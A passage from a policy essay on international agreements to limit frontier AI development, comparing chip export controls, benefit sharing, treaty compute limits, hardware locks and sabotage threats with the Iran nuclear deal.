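Optimists can reply that governments have never had such a good point of control. Many countries mine uranium, and one man's network spread Pakistan's centrifuge designs, but only a handful of companies make the most advanced chips, and they rely on a single supplier for their most important machines. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat advanced chips like enriched uranium, and the concentrated supply should make chips easier to control. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could track every new AI chip from the factory to the data centre, or halt production if tracking failed.

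The companies that control the supply of AI chips are in the United States, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea. This gives Washington and its partners leverage over a middle power and some leverage over China, but it gives no one much leverage over the United States. The argument that this leverage could restrain a state is strong for new chips but weaker for the millions already in use.

The advantage may not last either. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of AI capability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10,000 chips to train today would take about 120 in four years, few enough to hide in an ordinary building. The treaty they propose would ban the research behind these improvements, but a state outside the treaty could continue it.

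Sanctions are slow by comparison. Iran signed its interim agreement almost 17 months after the European oil embargo took full effect, and added thousands of centrifuges in the meantime. At the same rate of improvement, the number of chips needed would fall by almost four-fifths in 17 months. A coalition that wanted to use its control of chips would therefore have to act early, probably before most governments agreed that the danger justified acting.

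## What could be offered to a state that gave up frontier AI

Pressure alone might stop a middle power from building frontier AI if every chip supplier cooperated. If one large supplier defected, the pressure could become too weak, but an offered benefit might make up the difference. In the simple model, a defection reduces the pressure on such a state to 3, while its programme is worth 5. A benefit worth slightly more than 2, after allowing for the chance that it never arrives, would then be enough. For the United States or China, the benefit would have to exceed 19, which nobody could provide. Most proposals therefore address states that are behind in AI.

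### The nuclear model

The proposals draw on the bargain behind the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In December 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower told the UN that the United States would promote the peaceful uses of nuclear technology while trying to limit its dangers, a policy known as Atoms for Peace. The treaty built on this policy by promising help with peaceful nuclear energy to states that renounced nuclear weapons.

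In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) proposes a similar package for AI. Members would regulate frontier AI at home to prevent catastrophes, share its benefits with countries that would otherwise miss out, and keep advanced chips from states that undercut the rules. Sharing would compensate members for the cost of regulation. A member that broke the rules would risk being expelled and losing access to both chips and models.

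Such a bargain carries risks for both the supplier and the recipient, as past nuclear assistance shows. Canada gave India a research reactor for peaceful use, with heavy water from the United States, and India used plutonium from it in its 1974 nuclear test. The United States supplied the Tehran Research Reactor in 1967 but stopped supplying its fuel after the 1979 revolution, and thirty years later Iran was still looking abroad for fuel. O'Keefe recognizes the risk to the supplier, that a state could leave the agreement and keep the chips and model weights it had received. He also notes that some people in developing countries feel the IAEA's assistance programmes have fallen short of their aims.

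### Chips, models and money

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) examines what governments and companies could share. The main options differ in how easily the giver can take them back.

| Benefit | How the state would receive it | If the giver breaks its promise | If the state cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Export licences or subsidized purchases | The state keeps its chips but gets no replacements | It can use the chips for banned training |
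| Rented computing power | Credit with a foreign cloud company | Access ends at once | The giver can end access at once |
| Hosted models | Cheap or free use of models on foreign servers | Access ends at once | The giver can end access, but the state keeps any answers it copied |
| Downloaded models | A copy of the weights | The state keeps its copy | It can modify and misuse its copy |
| Money | Payments from a fund or a share of company profits | Future payments stop | The giver can stop future payments |

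Benefits that the giver can withdraw at once are the safest to offer a state that might cheat, but they least reassure a state that means to comply. Every form of sharing has this problem to some degree.

The terms on which a state that had given up frontier AI is offered cloud computing can reduce the risk of it building frontier AI anyway, though only a little. A cloud company can rent out direct control of its hardware, which suits engineers who want to design new kinds of AI, or it can offer ready-made tools for building applications. The tools would be the safer offer. The company could also monitor how customers use its chips and look for signs of large training runs.

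Money is more flexible, since the recipient can spend it on anything. Under one proposal, the Windfall Clause, AI companies would promise in advance to give away part of their profits above a very high threshold, but they would have little reason to promise much. Governments could pay instead, but Dennis and colleagues note that in 2023 only five of 31 donor countries exceeded the UN's target for foreign aid. Similarly, nobody had agreed to pay for the $300 billion reconstruction plan in the 2026 Iran memorandum.

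These benefits are inducements only if the state could not easily get them anyway. By early 2025, users in more than 150 countries had downloaded Meta's Llama 2 model. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were available in most countries, though not in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. To be worth much, an offer would have to include something scarcer, such as the newest chips or the best unreleased models, which governments are least willing to share.

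A government can also create the scarcity itself. Dennis and colleagues warn that leading AI states could restrict technology that would otherwise spread through ordinary trade, then offer to ease the restrictions in return for concessions. On Pauly's definition, easing them would be lifting a penalty, not offering an inducement. A Carnegie Endowment paper of May 2025 recommends a similar approach, urging Washington to use chips as leverage for deals with countries that could align with either superpower.

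A country offered such a deal may see it as dependence. Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of AI Benefit Sharing* predicts that benefit sharing will strengthen the United States and China more than the recipients. CNAS (2025) recommends that Washington support access to AI applications partly "to reduce demand for sovereign frontier compute". That aim makes sense for a government trying to limit frontier AI, but a leader who wants technological independence could quote the same sentence to argue against the deal.

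Even so, many governments want what Washington can offer. Israel and Qatar, which have no diplomatic relations, joined the same American-led AI framework within 48 hours of each other in January 2026, according to Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026). Neither had to give up a frontier programme to join, so this is evidence that access attracts partners but not that it can persuade a state to give one up.

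### A limited activity the state could keep

Iran agreed to a deal only after the United States accepted that Iran could keep enriching some uranium. The closest equivalent in AI would be to let a state run existing models and train small ones, which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would allow.

| Calculations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 | No permission needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | American and Chinese inspectors must approve the run, which may use only listed methods |
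| Above 10^24 | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |

Sixteen H100 chips would take about a week to reach the lower threshold. A university could therefore train small models freely, and companies could keep using existing models in monitored data centres. The draft sets a stricter limit of 10^23 on further training of models that predate the treaty.

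This would probably meet most of a middle power's economic needs. It would also let the government say, as Iran's did about enrichment, that it had accepted limits without giving up the technology. If the state kept half the value of its programme, V would fall from 5 to 2.5 in the simple model, and even the weaker pressure of 3 would be enough without any payment. But a government that wanted AI for prestige or defence would be less satisfied, and it might resent needing permission from American and Chinese inspectors.

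The harder problem is that the permitted activity uses the same equipment as the banned one. Iran's 5,060 centrifuges would have needed about a year to make enough material for one bomb. If a state kept 100,000 H100s to run models and switched them all to training, it could pass the limit of 10^24 calculations in less than three hours.

Scher and colleagues suggest connecting the chips with slow cables. With 2025 methods, chips have to exchange far more data to train a model than to run one, so slow cables would allow the chips to run models but not train them. It is the same idea as removing the pipework between Iran's stored centrifuges. Inspectors could watch for rewiring, but a training method that needed less communication between chips would weaken the safeguard.

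Existing models are also becoming more dangerous to keep using. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a halt must come before anyone trains a dangerous model, because otherwise governments would have to restrict running models as well as training them. A state that could keep running a model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos Preview would have more reason to accept the deal, but the deal would restrain it less. The enrichment concession did not have this problem, because Iran's old centrifuges did not become more useful during the negotiations.

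### Promises that officials can withdraw

A state would also have to believe that the benefits would last. Recent American chip policy gives it reason for doubt.

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that sorted countries into tiers and capped chip shipments to many of them. Turkel complains in *US AI Leadership Needs Smarter Controls* that the rule constrained even NATO allies such as Latvia, Estonia and Lithuania. The Trump administration announced in May that it would scrap the rule, two days before companies had to comply. The countries facing caps were pleased, but the reversal showed that a new president could discard the terms of access within months.

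Policy towards China changed even faster. In April 2025 the US government required Nvidia to obtain a licence to sell China the H20, a chip the company had designed to comply with earlier export controls. In July the government said it would grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give it 15 percent of the revenue from those sales. Congress did not vote on any of these changes. Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about whether the chips could be secretly tracked or shut down, which Nvidia denied, and discouraged Chinese companies from buying them.

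The United Arab Emirates fared better, but it had to wait. In May 2025 the Emirates and the United States announced plans for a huge data centre campus in Abu Dhabi. In November the Commerce Department allowed the Emirati company G42 to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips, with any further purchases requiring new licences. CNAS wanted conditions that would stop the Emirates and Saudi Arabia from overtaking the United States in compute, so even a favoured partner could expect Washington to limit what it received.

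Companies can withdraw hosted models with less formality still. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies that were majority-owned from China, wherever they operated.

None of these decisions broke a disarmament agreement, because nobody had given up an AI programme in return for access to chips. A formal bargain might be more stable, but chip access depends on the same kind of presidential discretion as the waivers on Iranian oil, and a government that remembers the American withdrawal from the Iran deal in 2018 will notice this.

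### What could bind the giver

Congress could pass a law requiring the government to grant chip licences for as long as inspectors certified that the state was complying. This would be stronger than a president's promise because a later Congress would have to act to undo it. But Congress would first have to approve generous terms for a country that had recently defied the United States, which it never did for Iran.

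A third party could hold some of the benefits. Scher and colleagues suggest putting important data centres in third countries, which could seize them if their owner left the treaty. The host could also protect the owner by promising to keep the machines running if a supplier backed out of the deal. The host would have to be independent, though. In 2023 Qatar, which was holding $6 billion of Iran's money, agreed with Washington not to release it.

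Chips already installed in the state's own buildings offer better protection, because a supplier can't easily take them back. But they last only a few years, and most of the protection would be lost if the supplier could switch them off remotely. Having several suppliers would help only if they decided independently. An American and a Chinese supplier might, but most of the companies that now make the best chips depend on the US government's goodwill.

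Hardware locks could divide control among several governments. Scher and colleagues mention chips that would stop working unless multiple parties regularly renewed their permission. The number of approvals required would matter a great deal. Suppose, for illustration, that three governments share control and each independently has an 80 percent chance of deciding correctly, renewing permission for a state that complies and refusing it to one that cheats. If all three had to approve, a complying state would have about a 51 percent chance of renewal and a cheating state about a 1 percent chance. If only two had to approve, the chances would be about 90 percent and 10 percent.

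| Chips keep working if | Chance that a complying state keeps its chips | Chance that a cheating state loses them |
|---|---|---|
| All three approve | 51% | 99% |
| At least two approve | 90% | 90% |
| At least one approves | 99% | 51% |

The first rule resembles snapback, under which a single government could restore the penalties. It is very good at punishing cheats, but it gives a complying state little better than an even chance of avoiding punishment. Requiring two approvals protects both sides fairly well. But if two of the three governments always followed Washington, the United States would in effect decide alone.

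### Whether penalties could return in time

Restoring sanctions through snapback took about 65 days, while the Iran deal aimed to keep breakout time at a year. That left about ten months in which the sanctions, or an attack, might have had some effect. In 65 days, 100,000 H100s could do more than 500 times as many calculations as the draft AI treaty allows for one training run.

Under the draft's faster timetable, a state accused of a breach would have to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. In those five days the same chips could still exceed the limit more than 40 times over. A procedure that starts with a complaint could deal with slow violations, such as building a secret data centre or obstructing inspectors, but not with a rapid breach of the limit.

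How much this matters depends on what a state could gain from a dash. Training a model above the limit might not give the state a lasting advantage, but if it built a system far more capable than anyone else's, sanctions might come too late to matter. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* argues that a state with sole access to superintelligence could probably dominate its rivals completely. On that view, an agreement has to prevent the dash, because no later penalty could make up for it.

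Chips that stop working unless the supplier regularly renews them would come closer to preventing a breach, since the supplier could cut them off without first proving one. But the supplier could also add a new demand at each renewal. A safeguard fast enough to stop a cheating state would therefore leave a complying state more exposed to such demands, which is the assurance dilemma again.

The state would want some recourse if the supplier cheated. It could keep some chips switched off under seal, as Iran kept its surplus centrifuges in storage. That would discourage cheating, but the state could bring chips back into use much faster than Iran could reinstall centrifuges. A safer start would be a small exchange like Iran's interim agreement of 2013. The state would earn each month's supply of computing power by complying the month before. Neither side would risk much at once, but the state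 would have given up little.

### Security for a state without frontier AI

A state that gave up frontier AI would have to live alongside states that still had it. It could worry about hacking, new weapons, or a rival so far ahead that resistance would be pointless. AI Frontiers says that Russia, for example, would take no comfort from an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes.

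*Chips for Peace* would do little about this fear, because the leading countries would keep developing frontier AI under safety rules. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is similarly unequal, although its five nuclear-weapon states promised to negotiate on disarmament. Dennis and colleagues note that other members have come to resent the inequality. The inequality could be worse with AI, because a state can't know what AI its rivals will have in five years, whereas a state without nuclear weapons knows roughly what its rivals' bombs can do.

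Scher and colleagues would put the same training limits on everyone, including the United States and China. Those two would still have most of the chips, the best existing models and control of the treaty's council, but their lead should stop growing. That would make giving up frontier AI much less dangerous for a middle power. But the United States and China would have to limit themselves first, or at least at the same time, and neither has agreed to do so.

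Without common limits, practical help might be worth more than promises. Dennis and colleagues suggest sharing AI that strengthens defences against hacking, which would also protect the giver from attacks that spread across borders. Because a model that finds security holes can also help attackers, the giver would probably insist on hosting it. The recipient's defence would then depend on a service that the giver might switch off in a crisis. An ally could go further and promise to defend the state, as the United States promises South Korea, but a state like Iran doesn't have that option.

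The draft treaty offers one written coercive assurance that the Iran deal lacked. A member that uses force against an AI project must not use it as a pretext for regime change or seizing territory. The attacker must publicly state what would end the operation, and must stop once the coalition has verified that the threat is gone. But the attacker would judge the initial evidence itself, and the council could not rule against the United States or China without their consent. The 2011 UN resolution on Libya also had a limited purpose, and Qaddafi's government still fell.

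Pauly told the Belfer Center that he studied nuclear programmes because they should be the hardest cases for believable assurances, so an idea that works there "should travel". Frontier AI may be even harder, because a promise of restraint would have to cover capabilities that do not yet exist.

### Threats of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that threats can provide the restraint that promises can't. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* sets out the reasoning in steps: China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence, so it prepares to sabotage the American project, and the United States backs down to avoid a world war. Neither government has to trust the other, because each can stop the other from racing ahead.

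*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that the threat might work without any attack, if governments avoided provocative projects for fear of one. It compares this to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited missile defences so that the United States and the Soviet Union would both remain vulnerable. A state that gave up frontier AI but could still sabotage other countries' projects would have some protection against broken promises. Few middle powers could make such a threat against the United States or China, so this protection would mostly serve the superpowers against each other.

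The main objection is Pauly's assurance dilemma. To make a threat of sabotage believable, a government might break into its rival's data centres in advance and station missiles within range. Those preparations would remain if the rival complied, so the rival could doubt that complying would keep it safe. Israel and the United States attacked Iran twice while further talks were scheduled, which gives other governments reason to doubt that negotiating will protect them.

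The timing of sabotage makes this worse. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* points out that nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation after an attack, whereas sabotage has to disable a project before it succeeds. The attacker would have to guess how close its rival was to succeeding. A state running permitted models in a large data centre could look from outside much like one that was cheating, and might be attacked by mistake.

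Threats of sabotage could still work despite this objection. In the experiment by Cebul and colleagues, a coercer's strength made its threats more believable and its assurances less so, but the effect on threats was larger. A threat of sabotage might therefore restrain a state on balance, especially one that had not taken earlier threats seriously. The threat would be safer if combined with inspections, which could show an attacker that a complying state had nothing worth attacking.

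### Rewarding states that start programmes

Paying a state to give up frontier AI may encourage others to start building it. Iran won permission to enrich after it had installed thousands of centrifuges, while governments that never built any received no special deal. If the reward for abandoning frontier AI were large, a government with no serious AI ambitions might build a data centre just to be paid for closing it.

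The usual reply is to also reward states that never start a programme. Membership of *Chips for Peace* would be open to most states willing to follow its rules, whether or not they had a programme to give up. Suppose starting a programme costs a government 2 and the reward for stopping is 5. If only states that stop are rewarded, a government gains 3 by starting and then stopping. If every state without a programme receives 5, a government that starts and then stops still ends up with 3, which is 2 less than if it had never started.

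This is expensive if the reward is money. Paying 30 governments would cost 150, compared with 15 for paying three that already had programmes, assuming no other government then started one. Access to hosted models would be cheaper to share widely, because each extra user costs the provider only the computing power used. But Dennis and colleagues cite research suggesting that sharing technology can bring a lagging state close enough to the leaders to make it want to race.

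Penalties reduce the temptation too. Iran lost far more in oil revenue than it gained from the interim agreement, so no state would copy Iran for the money. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a scheme in which certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones, so a state that broke the rules would lose customers as well as suppliers. The temptation is still greater with AI than with nuclear weapons, because an AI programme can earn money while its owner waits for an offer.

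Another difficulty with equal rewards is that a state with a large programme has more to give up than one with none, and may refuse the standard terms. Negotiators could compensate it for its equipment, but only for what it owned before a fixed date, so that newcomers would have no reason to build more. They would have to keep to that date when the next state with a large programme held out for a better deal.
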